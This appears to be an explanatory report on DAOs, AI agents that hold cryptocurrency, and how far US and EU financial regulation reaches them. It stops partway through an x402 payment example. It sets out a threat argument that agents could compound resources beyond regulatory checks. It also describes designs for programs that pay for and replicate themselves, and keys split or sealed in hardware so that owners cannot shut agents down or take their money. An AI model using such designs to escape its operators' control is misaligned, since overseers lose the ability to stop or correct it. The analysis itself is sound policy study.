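# DAOs, crypto-funded AI agents and the reach of financial regulation

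## Background: money without intermediaries and the question of limits on AI agents

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together and whose past entries are very hard to change. Anyone can hold and send money on it without opening a bank account or proving who they are. Developers have since used such ledgers to build exchanges and lending services that run as programs, as well as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that govern funds or software by votes recorded on, or carried out through, a blockchain. More recently, they have enabled AI systems to spend cryptocurrency. Financial law works largely by licensing firms and requiring them to back the risks they take with their owners' money. It is unclear how well that works when an AI system holds the money and no financial firm acts as an intermediary, and much depends on how the technology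 works.

### One payment, from signature to settlement

Suppose Bob wants to send Alice one ether, the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. Bob has a wallet, which is software that manages his private key, a very large secret number. His public address on the blockchain derives from this key. The Ethereum project's guide *Transactions* describes a payment like this one. Bob's wallet composes a short message with Alice's address, the amount, the highest fee he will pay and a running count of his transactions, then signs it with the private key. Any computer on the network can use the signature to confirm that the holder of the key authorised the payment, without needing the key itself or Bob's name.

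The wallet broadcasts the message, which joins a pool of pending transactions. A validator, one of the computers that add entries to the ledger, then includes it in a batch of transactions called a block. In the guide's example, Bob pays a fee of 0.0042 ether, of which the network destroys 0.00399 and the validator keeps 0.00021. The block later becomes "justified" and then "finalized", after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. No bank approved the payment or can recall it. If Bob sent it to the wrong address, he can get it back only if whoever holds the key to that address returns it.

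Whoever controls the key therefore controls the money. People who keep their own keys have self-custody. Many customers instead leave the key with a company, such as an exchange. They then have something closer to a bank balance, because the company can refuse a withdrawal and a court can order it to do so.

Bob could also have sent his transaction to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) gave the example of a customer who locks up $500 for a website. The contract pays the builder when the customer agrees that the site is finished. If the two disagree, a judge named in the contract decides after seven days.

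A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. It is a smart contract with a list of balances, and sending 50 digital dollars means calling a function that lowers one balance and raises another. The companies that issue the large dollar stablecoins can usually block an address or freeze its balance, whereas ether has no issuer that could do this.

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, means trading, lending and borrowing through smart contracts. Uniswap, one of the largest DeFi exchanges, consists of pools of tokens that members of the public deposit. A trader puts one token into a pool, takes another out at a price set by a formula, and pays a small fee. Most people reach Uniswap through a website (its front end), but the contracts also work without it for anyone who calls them directly.

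### How a DAO makes a decision

Uniswap is also a good example of how a DAO works. Its DAO controls a treasury and certain settings of the exchange, including whether part of the trading fees goes to the protocol. People vote with a governance token called UNI, which anyone can buy. More tokens give a holder more votes, and holders can delegate their votes to someone else.

In November 2025 the company that developed Uniswap and the foundation that supports it proposed a plan called UNIfication. The plan, written by Adams, Ng and Walsh, would switch on the protocol's share of the fees, use it to destroy UNI over time, and destroy 100 million UNI from the treasury at once. Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, a proposal starts with at least seven days of discussion on a forum. It then needs 10 million UNI in favour in a five-day poll held off the blockchain. To start the binding vote, someone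 with 1 million UNI delegated to them must submit the proposal as code. Voting opens two days later and lasts a week, and the proposal needs 40 million UNI in favour to pass.

The code for UNIfication consisted of eight function calls. The first sent 100 million UNI from the treasury to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. Holders voted more than 125 million tokens for the plan and 742 against it, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025), which put the price of UNI that day at $5.92. At that price, the tokens to be destroyed were worth about $590 million. A compulsory two-day delay followed, giving users who disliked the decision time to withdraw. Someone then sent the transaction that triggered the eight calls, which anyone could have done, so no treasurer had to release the tokens. However, three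 of the calls recorded legal agreements, including a services contract with the development company that people had negotiated, with a law firm advising one side.

Many DAOs rely on people for much more than this. Some hold their votes off the blockchain, where a vote can't move money by itself. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that almost all of these use a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when enough of its keyholders sign. The Ethereum project's guide *What is a DAO?* says there are usually five to twenty keyholders, most of them publicly known. They are supposed to carry out the members' decisions, but the blockchain does not force them to.

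A few people can also decide votes on the blockchain. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined four large DAOs (Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap) and found that in many votes the three biggest voters could settle the outcome if they agreed.

Other systems give a small group emergency powers. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and settles them there. Its token holders elect a Security Council of twelve, and Arbitrum's *Security Council Elections 101* explains that any nine members can change the network's software immediately. In April 2026 the council used this power to move 30,766 ether out of the reach of a thief who had robbed another project. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) records that it did so without the thief's key or a vote of token holders. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*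 (2026) put the value at about $71 million. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether. Most of the members who replied on the forum approved, but several asked the council to publish rules on when it may do this again.

### Software that pays its own way

Buterin described a DAO as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". An AI agent automates the edges too. It is an AI system that plans and acts through tools to pursue a goal, with little step-by-step direction. Most current agents rely on a large language model, which breaks an instruction into tasks and carries them out with a browser, code editor or other program. An agent's operator is the person or firm that deploys it and can change it or switch it off.

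An agent without money can use only what its operator has set up for it. Once it can sign payments, it can rent a server, buy data, hire a freelancer or place a trade, and it can keep what it earns. Banks are poorly suited to this because they open accounts for people and registered firms. Xu's *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues for putting agents on blockchains mainly because an agent can't get a passport, but any program can generate a pair of keys and start transacting at once. Xu regards this as liberation and wants agents to become the economic peers of humans.

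Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, see the same properties as a reason for concern. They would class access to cryptocurrency alone as a dangerous capability, the term AI developers use for abilities that warrant testing before release, because cryptocurrency is so easily exchanged for other resources. Agents with wallets already trade and take payment.

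However, a wallet does not make an agent independent, because the agent still runs on a computer that somebody owns. An agent may be very good at deciding for itself and still have no execution autonomy, meaning no ability to resist someone changing, blocking or shutting down the program.

People were thinking about this problem long before language models. In *autonomous agents*, a message to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, Back (1998) imagined a market in processor time and storage where programs would pay their own way and spend their profits on spreading. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz described a version that used bitcoin in a 2011 proposal, and the programmer Gregory Maxwell developed the idea. In *StorJ*, Maxwell (2011) sketched a file-hosting site that charges in bitcoin, pays for its own hosting and, when it has money to spare, rents another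 server and starts a copy of itself there. The program would not be intelligent enough to find new hosts, so it would buy instructions from people, who would also fund the new copy and get their money back with interest if it did well. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether code could replace a company's management by earning revenue, paying people for work and finding hardware to run on. Because the owner of a machine could turn the program off or rewrite it to take all the money, he proposed spreading the program and its key over as many as a thousand computers, so that any 501 of them together could sign a payment but no smaller group could. By 2014 he was separating DAOs, which need people, from "autonomous agents", which could run without anyone knowing they exist. His example was again a hosting service that rents more servers as its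 profits grow.

### The argument that the limits may fail

Put these pieces next to financial law and they suggest an argument:

1. More resources help with almost any goal.
2. Agents, or firms that AI runs, could outgrow the others if they reinvest without limit.
3. Licences, capital rules and courts normally check such growth.
4. Those checks act through banks, registered firms and identifiable people.
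5. Permissionless systems, which are open to anyone without an application or an identity check, need none of these.
6. So the checks may fail.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Marino and Juels take it from the literature on AI alignment, where money is a standard example of something a system would seek in pursuit of nearly any final goal. The system need not be greedy or malicious, since even an agent whose job is to cure a disease can use a bigger budget.

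The growth in step 2 is compound interest. If two firms each earn 10 per cent a year on what they own, but one pays half its earnings to its owners and the other reinvests everything, after fifty years the first will be about 11 times its original size and the second about 117 times. An agent has no shareholders to pay or retirement to save for, so unless its operator takes the profits, it could reinvest everything indefinitely. But the calculation rests on a strong assumption, that the firm still earns 10 per cent when it is a hundred times bigger. A profitable trade attracts imitators, and a small market can absorb only so much money. Step 2 describes what could happen if an agent kept finding good uses for its earnings, which blockchains don't guarantee.

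Step 3 is easy to overstate. A licensing rule forbids a business activity without registration or authorisation, and a capital rule makes a financial firm fund itself partly with its owners' money, in proportion to its risks. A bank therefore needs more of its owners' money before it can double its lending, but a software company can double its sales without meeting such a requirement. Cryptocurrency can't free an agent from rules that never limited its kind of growth, so the argument depends on which activities the rules cover.

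The case for step 4 is strongest for payments. Marino and Juels describe banks as a chokepoint, since governments make them identify their customers (the "know your customer" duty, or KYC), watch for suspicious transfers and freeze accounts. But courts may not need a bank or a registered firm to act against. The chief evidence is the Ooki case, where a US federal court gave judgment against a DAO that had no company behind it. The extent of token holders', developers' and operators' personal liability matters just as much, because a judge who can't seize an agent's wallet may still be able to fine the person who launched it.

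Step 5 is almost literally true of holding and sending ether. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification among the basic features of cryptocurrency. Step 5 is less true of stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, and Arbitrum's council has shown that people can be in charge of a whole network. How true the step is therefore depends largely on what agents hold in practice, who else has a copy of the key, and whether the people who pay them go through an exchange that checks identities.

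Even if the first five steps hold, step 6 also requires the agent to turn its money into computing power. An agent that can receive and send money without a bank has escaped one kind of control, but to grow it must rent servers from identifiable companies with terms of service. Marino and Juels accept that authorities can intervene where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money or goods, but answer that a careful agent could pick exchanges with lax checks, or pay in stablecoins and never need ordinary money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, go further and argue that AI systems able to pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement are a near-term possibility. Allen and colleagues also name unstoppable autonomous agents as a danger, but leave the question of which threats are realistic to research. The most useful evidence on that question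 comes from attempts by agents to rent servers and copy themselves, and from cases where an issuer, an exchange or a hosting company has tried to cut someone off.

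## What licensing and capital rules cover and what they leave out

Financial law sets no general limit on how much anyone may own. A person can hold $10 billion in ether, and buy more, without a financial regulator's permission. The law mostly restricts services people provide to others, such as taking deposits, sending money or running an exchange. An unlicensed agent with a large wallet therefore hasn't necessarily escaped regulation, and the fair comparison is with a rich human who does the same things.

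### Other people's money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tells countries to license or register anyone who exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto as a business "for or on behalf of" another person. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires firms to be authorised before they provide clients with any of ten kinds of crypto service, from custody to investment advice. Neither requirement applies to spending or investing one's own crypto.

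People who trade only for themselves do face some rules. In the United States, anyone who buys and sells securities for their own account as a regular business is a dealer and must register. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to widen this category to include firms that regularly supply liquidity to a market, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down that November. EU law generally lets a firm trade securities and derivatives for itself without a licence, but not if it uses high-frequency algorithms. Some futures contracts have position limits, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed American company must disclose it, and the buyer of a controlling stake in a bank needs approval. Several of these rules could apply to an AI agent trading shares at high speed, or to a human using the same software.

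Bill Hwang's firm Archegos shows how far a human could go under these rules. It was a family office, managing only his family's money, so it was exempt from the registration that other investment advisers face. According to US prosecutors, Archegos turned about $1.5 billion into more than $35 billion in the year to March 2021 and built positions worth $160 billion. It largely used swaps, contracts in which a bank passes on the gains and losses on shares that the client never owns. No licence or capital rule capped those positions. They were limited only by the collateral the banks demanded, which was too low. When the share prices fell, Archegos collapsed within days and the banks lost more than $10 billion in total. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

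So most of the gap in licensing exists for humans too. The difference is that prosecutors could put Hwang on trial. Laws against fraud, manipulation and tax evasion apply to everyone, licensed or not, but enforcing them requires finding a person. An agent that hides its operator may escape them in practice, and extending the licensing rules to agents wouldn't fix that enforcement problem.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so even when it trades for "its own" account, the money in its wallet belongs to somebody else, usually the operator. If the operator put in their own savings, the agent is in much the same legal position as any other trading program. But if they sold the public a share of the agent's profits, securities law probably applies. US law treats a scheme as a security if it pools investors' money and promises them a return from other people's efforts, and the seller must register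 it or qualify for an exemption. Rules for investment funds may apply as well. An agent can avoid these rules by reinvesting its earnings to grow rather than raising money from the public.

### FinCEN's users and exchangers

In the United States, the main distinction between handling one's own money and handling other people's comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN (2013) defines a "user" as a person who obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An "exchanger" is in the business of exchanging virtual currency for ordinary money or other virtual currency. An "administrator" is in the business of issuing a virtual currency and has the authority to withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators who accept and transmit virtual currency, or who buy or sell it, are money transmitters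 unless an exemption applies. They must register, keep records and report suspicious transactions, while users have none of these duties.

These definitions are easier to apply to someone who spends crypto on goods than to someone who trades it. In the same guidance, FinCEN classed anyone who creates units of a decentralised currency and sells them for dollars as a money transmitter. Read literally, that covered a hobbyist who mined one bitcoin and sold it. FinCEN retreated from this position in two rulings in January 2014. They classed as users both miners who sell what they have mined for their own purposes and a company that invested in crypto only for its own account. The operator of an agent that pays for a server from its own key, takes payment for its work and invests what is left looks like a user at every stage.

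Allen and colleagues similarly argue that regulation has applied mainly where people swap crypto for ordinary money, because FinCEN put the duties on exchangers and administrators. An agent that keeps its own keys and pays other agents directly can avoid those swaps. They don't think this settles the matter, because an agent may also set up and run services for someone else, which makes it hard to say who the operator is. If no human directs the transactions, they find it unclear whom the rules could be enforced against.

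That difficulty arises only once there is a violation. An agent that merely spends and invests its operator's money is not transmitting money for anyone, so FinCEN would have no unregistered business to pursue even if it knew who ran the agent.

FinCEN's guidance of May 2019 made a similar distinction for services that hide where crypto came from. Under the guidance, someone who accepts customers' crypto and sends it on in a way that conceals its source is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies software that people use to conceal their own payments is not. According to Allen and colleagues, the American prosecution over Tornado Cash, one such service, relied on this guidance, and the argument concerned running the service rather than writing the code. An agent that pays through such a service is only a customer, but one that runs the service for others is doing what the guidance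 counts as money transmission.

### When the agent or its host is a money business

Some researchers more readily treat agents as regulated. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that make payments, calls an autonomous financial agent, among other things, a financial intermediary "bound by regulatory requirements". But its definition covers any software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and makes transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, even if it has no customer. Many of these agents would be users under FinCEN's definitions, so the label is too broad.

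Mao and colleagues also grade agents from level 0, where the agent gives advice and humans act on it, to level 3, where humans only set high-level goals and constraints. An agent's level matters a good deal for security but has little bearing on licensing. A level 3 agent investing its operator's savings can be on the user side, while a level 1 agent that forwards payments between strangers, with a human approving anything unusual, may well be a money transmitter.

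The stricter view is more convincing for companies that host other people's agents. FinCEN's 2019 guidance gives four things to look at when a company helps someone hold crypto:

- who owns the crypto
- where it is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain
- whether the company has total independent control over it

Suppose a company runs shopping agents for 10,000 customers and keeps all the private keys. The customers own the money, but they can reach it only through the company, which could send it anywhere. FinCEN would probably treat the company as a hosted wallet provider, which is a type of money transmitter. If each customer keeps the key on their own laptop and the company supplies only the software, the company probably isn't a money transmitter. Some arrangements fall in between and require signatures from both the customer and the company for each payment.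 Under FinCEN's guidance, a provider that only adds the second signature is not a money transmitter, because it can't move the money alone.

The agent's own business can raise the same problem. An agent that sells translations for stablecoins is taking payment for a service, but one that accepts stablecoins from one stranger and passes them to another for a fee is transmitting money. The exemption for payments that are part of selling some other service doesn't apply there, because moving the money is the whole service. An agent that advertises a standing offer to swap ether for dollars with anyone looks like an exchanger.

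Automation doesn't change these answers. In 2019 FinCEN concluded that the owner-operator of a kiosk that swaps cash for bitcoin is a money transmitter, even though the machine does all the work. It applied the same reasoning to blockchain programs that accept and transmit value, where the duties may fall on the program, its owners or operators, or both. It's hard to see how a program could register with the Treasury, but FinCEN made clear that an owner can't use automation as a defence. Under federal criminal law, anyone who knowingly controls, directs or owns all or part of an unlicensed money transmitting business also faces up to five years in prison.

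Almost every American state also has its own licence for money transmitters, and the definitions differ. A guide from the law firm Fenwick, *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, lists these state regimes among the unsettled questions for companies in this market, and warns that laws written for human decisions may not deal well with payments that an AI system starts. Fenwick advises companies on their risks, so it has reason to be cautious, but a start-up that gives wallets to its customers' agents still can't safely assume that it falls outside all of these laws.

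### Services without an intermediary

An agent might try to collect money from the public without becoming a firm, by deploying a smart contract that people deposit funds into. Recital 22 of MiCA seems to leave room for this, because it excludes from the regulation crypto services that operate "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary".

The same recital limits the exclusion by keeping partly decentralised services inside the regulation and by covering people who control a service indirectly as well as those who provide it. MiCA doesn't define "fully decentralised", and recitals help interpret a law but aren't binding. It is therefore uncertain how a court would treat an exchange whose contracts nobody can change but whose website belongs to a company, or a lending service whose code five keyholders can replace. Under FATF's 2021 guidance, the creators, owners or operators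 of a DeFi service may count as a crypto business if they keep control or sufficient influence over it, even if the service looks decentralised.

An agent's ability to decide for itself doesn't make its service decentralised either. If it manages clients' crypto, whoever provides the service through the agent is an intermediary in the ordinary sense. To come within recital 22, the agent would have to give up its own control over the contract and ensure that nobody else had any. It would then struggle to raise its fees, fix a bug or move the deposits elsewhere, and these are the powers that would make the contract most useful to an agent trying to accumulate resources.

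The recital hardly matters for an agent that invests only its operator's money, because there is no client and MiCA's licensing rules don't apply anyway. American law has no equally broad exclusion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, won a judgment against Ooki DAO for offering leveraged trading through smart contracts without registering.

### What a capital rule limits

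Capital rules limit how much a financial firm can borrow against its owners' money, but not how fast that money may grow. The basic international standard for banks comes from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors. It requires capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's assets after multiplying each by a percentage for its riskiness. Take a bank with $100 million of capital that makes only ordinary business loans with a weight of 100 per cent. It can lend

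$100 million ÷ 0.08 = $1.25 billion,

or 12.5 times its capital. Depositors and other lenders supply the remaining $1.15 billion. To lend another $125 million, the bank has to find $10 million more from its shareholders or its profits. Banks must hold further buffers on top of the 8 per cent, so 12.5 is a maximum for assets of this kind. Safer assets have lower weights and allow more borrowing, up to a separate limit of about 33 times capital that ignores risk. In the standard the committee published for crypto in 2022, the riskiest tokens have a weight of 1,250 per cent. Since 8 per cent of 1,250 per cent is 100 per cent, a bank would have to fund those tokens entirely with its own capital.

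Other licensed firms face much lighter requirements. Under MiCA, an exchange or custodian must hold capital equal to a fixed minimum (€150,000 at most) or a quarter of its fixed overheads for the previous year, whichever is larger. An exchange can therefore multiply its trading volume without adding much capital, as long as its overheads don't rise in step.

The agent from the earlier argument, by comparison, reinvests everything it earns. If it has no debts, it funds all its assets with its own money and would pass any capital test. Capital rules would not slow its compound growth even if they applied to it. They could matter only if the agent borrowed to grow faster.

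On a blockchain, an agent can borrow without a name or a credit history, but it has to lock up collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose it deposits $100 of ether in a lending contract with a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 75 per cent. It borrows $75 in stablecoins, buys more ether and deposits that too, which lets it borrow another $56.25, and so on. If L is the loan-to-value ratio, the total it can hold for each dollar of its own approaches

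1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1/(1 − L).

With L at 0.75, this comes to 4. The agent has about $273 of ether after three loans and about $383 after ten. It can never hold more than $400, of which $300 is debt.

Leverage like this can speed up growth considerably. If the assets earn 10 per cent a year and the loans charge 6 per cent, the agent makes $40 on its $400, pays $18 in interest and keeps $22, a return of 22 per cent on its own $100. However, the position is fragile because lending contracts let outsiders repay part of a loan and take the collateral at a discount once the debt passes a set share of the collateral's value. If that share is 80 per cent, an agent with $300 of debt faces liquidation when its ether falls from $400 to $375, a drop of only 6.25 per cent, which can happen in a day. An agent that limited its holdings to three times its own money could survive a drop of almost 17 per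 cent, so a sensible agent would stay well below the maximum.

Crypto futures allow much more leverage. A trader posts a deposit, called margin, and gains or loses on a far larger position. In 2025 Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, allowed bitcoin positions of up to 40 times the margin. If the margin runs low, the exchange forcibly closes the position, usually before the whole deposit is lost.

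| Arrangement | Assets or exposure per $1 of own money | Price fall that wipes out the $1 |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | $1 | 100% |
| Repeated on-chain borrowing at 75% | up to $4 | 25% |
| Bank at the 8% minimum, ordinary business loans | up to $12.50 | 8% |
| Futures at 40 times | $40 | 2.5% |

On 10 and 11 October 2025, after prices fell suddenly, exchanges forcibly liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

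The regulated bank can borrow more than three times as much against its capital as the unregulated agent can from a lending contract. People leave money in banks without demanding collateral, partly because governments insure deposits and supervise the banks, and a bank's loans don't face liquidation whenever their market price dips. A lending contract has no information about the borrower, and there is nobody to sue if the borrower defaults, so collateral is the only protection. Futures give the agent more exposure than a bank has, but one bad hour in the market can wipe out its capital, so they are a poor basis for steady growth over decades.

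An agent would benefit from being exempt from capital rules mainly if it could borrow heavily without collateral, as a bank does. Lenders might one day offer that to agents with long records of repayment. If the agent took deposits from the public, it would be doing what banking licences exist to control. If it borrowed from a few professional lenders, its position would be much like that of Archegos, and the main restraint would be the lenders' caution.

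### The law in December 2026

Congress has tried to redraw some of these lines but has not yet succeeded. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) would divide supervision of crypto markets between the SEC and the CFTC. Under the version the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, people would not have to register with either agency just for publishing code, running the computers that process transactions or offering a website for a DeFi service. Both agencies would keep their powers against fraud and manipulation. The House version would also prevent developers who never control customers' funds from being treated as money transmitters.

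The Senate has been less willing. *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026) listed DeFi among three disputes that kept the bill from the 60 votes it needed, along with ethics rules and interest on stablecoins. On 15 September, a motion to take up the bill failed 49–50, which left the bill pending (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Democrats then won Congress in the November elections, and *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026) reported that the bill would expire on 3 January 2027.

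The SEC and the CFTC can write their own rules in the meantime. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee and sponsored the bill, told an audience in October that rulemaking alone can't give the market the certainty it needs, according to PYMNTS's *Clarity Act Sponsor Says SEC, CFTC Crypto Rules Cannot Replace Legislation* (2026). The bill deals with intermediaries and the people who build DeFi services, so whether it passes makes little difference to an agent that spends and invests its operator's money, but matters much more to a programmer who writes a lending contract for agents.

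Lawmakers have begun to discuss agents directly, though only in passing. On 2 September Hill's committee held a hearing that touched on AI agents and payments. The House Financial Services Committee's staff memo, *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), shows that the hearing was about the economy in general, with witnesses from banking, crypto and the New York Stock Exchange. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, Representative Bill Foster argued that a legally traceable person must stand behind any agent operating in finance. This would be a much bigger change than the CLARITY Act. FinCEN's present rules don't require users to register, so Foster's proposal, taken literally, would put a duty on people who pay with their own money, or at least on those who let software pay for them.

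Heath Tarbert, the president of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told the same hearing that without American stablecoin rules, agents might have used offshore dollar tokens with weaker backing. Circle would gain if agents used USDC instead. In his written testimony, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert (2026) also argued that public blockchains make payments easy to trace, but that tracing is no substitute for identifying customers or having accountable managers. A regulator can trace the payments into an agent's wallet without knowing who is responsible for the agent.

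FinCEN's recent work on crypto still concentrates on firms. In April 2026, it and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties for stablecoin issuers (summarised in Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI, including more autonomous agents, could change retail financial services. Retail finance means firms serving consumers, so an agent that trades for its operator's wallet and has no customers is at most marginal to the review.

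Much of the political interest is in the more ordinary problem of who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records that Foster raised it in June, when he worried about legal certainty after an agent's payment goes wrong. It came up again at a House hearing on 2 December. According to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026), the payments company FIS wants liability to follow the rules of whichever payment system the agent used. That could work for cards, because card networks have procedures for disputing and reversing a purchase. Ethereum has no such procedure, so a customer whose agent paid in ether would have to recover the money from the seller or from whoever supplied the agent.

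## How an AI agent holds and controls cryptocurrency

Who holds the private key mostly determines whether anyone can stop a bad payment before it happens. Suppose Bob sets aside $500 in USDC for an agent to buy market data for him. The agent chooses what to buy, but every payment must be signed with the private key, and Bob has to decide where to keep that key. His decision determines who can spend the $500, but it has much less effect on who can switch the agent off.

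| Where the key is | Who can spend | Who can stop the spending | Who can switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a company | The agent within set limits, and Bob; also the company, if it has full control of the key | Bob and the company | Bob, his hosting company, and the supplier of the AI model |
| Split between Bob and the agent by a smart-contract wallet | The agent within set limits; Bob without limit | Bob | The same people |
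| On the server that runs the agent | The agent, Bob, and anyone who breaks in | Bob, by moving the money or stopping the server | The same people |
| Sealed in protected hardware | Only the program inside | Nobody, unless the program allows for it | Whoever runs the machine, and the supplier of the AI model |

In all four cases Circle, as the issuer of USDC, could also freeze the money.

### Keys with a company

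Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, sells wallets designed for agents. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets*, the wallet's key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure, where the language model has no access to it, and the customer can cap what the agent spends per session and per transaction. According to Eco, a company that builds stablecoin payment tools, the agent sends a request to a signing service, a separate program checks the request against the caps, and an isolated part of the computer signs only after that check. No person approves individual payments. A malicious web page might still trick the model into a foolish purchase, but the model can't leak the key or skip the check because both are kept outside it.

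Whether Coinbase "holds" the money is debatable. An article on Binance's site reports that Coinbase calls the wallets self-custodial because users can export their keys. BlockEden.xyz (2026), which runs blockchain infrastructure, writes that even Coinbase's developers lose access to them. If so, Coinbase lacks the total independent control that FinCEN looks for in a hosted wallet provider. But Coinbase can still refuse to sign transactions. The Paypers, a payments news site, lists transaction screening among the product's features, and a court could presumably order Coinbase to stop signing for a particular agent. Bob would then have to export the key before the agent could pay anyone.

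### Limits inside a smart-contract wallet

Bob can have the blockchain enforce the limits instead. His $500 sits in a smart contract that acts as his wallet. His own key, which he keeps away from the agent, can change the contract's rules. The agent gets a second key, usually called a session key, that works only within those rules. The rules might limit the agent to $20 a day and four approved data sellers, and make the key expire on 31 December. Whenever the agent tries to pay, the contract checks the signature, the date, the recipient and the day's total, and rejects the payment if any of them is wrong. It can also require Bob's signature for payments over $10. If Bob changes his mind, he can cancel the session key by sending a transaction.

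The main benefit is that Bob knows how much he can lose. If the agent goes wrong and he notices a week later, he loses at most $140. But if the limit were $20 per payment, with no daily limit, an agent making one payment a second could empty the wallet in 25 seconds. Allen and colleagues therefore discuss limiting the rate of transactions as well as spending, along with "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They think agents need such limits because an agent gets a bad reputation only after the money has gone, and there is no platform operator to reverse the payment.

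A list of approved recipients also doesn't prevent every loss. If Bob approves a DeFi exchange, the agent may be able to swap his dollars for a worthless token there without breaking any rule.

Businesses have good reason to want these limits. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the economic value of agents comes from widening the range of tasks people can safely delegate, and that giving software as much freedom as possible is the wrong aim.

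*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 377 problems reported in 75 open-source projects for crypto-using agents. Missing security controls were the most common problem. Projects that dealt with authorisation failures typically separated the signing key from the rest of the agent or added a confirmation step. Of the 376 problems whose handling the researchers could examine, only 205 received a substantive response.

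### Keys on the agent's own server

The simplest arrangement is to put the key in a file on the server where the agent runs. The same article on Binance's site claims that many agent projects leave keys on disk or write them into the agent's code, and that this has led to thefts and accidental losses. The article presents Coinbase's product as the safer alternative, so it may exaggerate the problem, but the claim is consistent with what developers report.

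When the key is in a file, the agent, Bob and any thief who gets into the server can each send all $500 anywhere at any moment. Bob can also copy the key, empty the wallet and delete the program. Anyone who sends the agent a gift is trusting him not to, even though people often describe such an agent as having its own money. It makes little difference if the agent generated the key itself, because Bob can search the server's disk and memory. He loses control only if the agent copies the key to a machine he can't reach and spends the money from there.

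### Keys sealed in hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation. It is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read the program's secrets or alter the program as it runs. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code inside. If an agent generates its key in a TEE and the code contains no way to reveal it, Bob never gets the key. He can publish the code and the attestation so strangers can check that he isn't secretly spending the agent's funds himself.

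Unlike a sealed agent, which keeps the key from its owner, Coinbase's agent wallets use similar hardware to keep the key from the agent, so that the owner stays in charge. BlockEden.xyz traces Coinbase's design to earlier experiments with agents in TEEs by Flashbots, a blockchain research company, and Nous Research, an AI developer. Marino and Juels describe a more ambitious version, in which developers can run agents built with ElizaOS, a popular toolkit, on Oasis, a blockchain network made up of TEEs.

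Allen and colleagues note that these seals require users to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the hardware's own key, and that attackers may still find a way in. An attestation is also of little use to outsiders if the code is secret, because they can confirm that a certain program is running but not what it does.

More importantly for Bob, a TEE protects secrets but can't prevent whoever runs the machine from unplugging it. If the only copy of the key was inside, the money may be stuck for good, so a designer who wants the agent to survive has to arrange for another TEE to receive the key. Many agents also rely on a language model run by an outside company, which can close the account. The program would then still hold the money but have no model to decide how to spend it. Bob could have kept control of the money by writing a monthly limit or a stop command into the program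 before he sealed it.

### One payment through x402

Agents can use these wallets to pay websites through x402, a payment standard that came out of Coinbase. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers reserved for payments but hardly anyone used. Allen and colleagues blame the failure of earlier micropayments on the effort of deciding whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make that decision quickly under a policy Bob sets once. Cards are poorly suited to such small purchases because they carry fixed fees. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, at which a one-cent purchase would cost the seller about thirty cents in fees.

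Suppose Bob's agent wants a market report that costs one cent. It requests the report much as a browser requests a page. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, and the address to pay. The agent's wallet then signs an authorisation. In an example from Avalanche, another blockchain whose documentation walks through such a payment, the authorisation contains:

- the payer's and the seller's addresses
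- the amount, written as 10,000 millionths of a dollar
- a start time and an end time, 65 seconds apart
- a number that works only once

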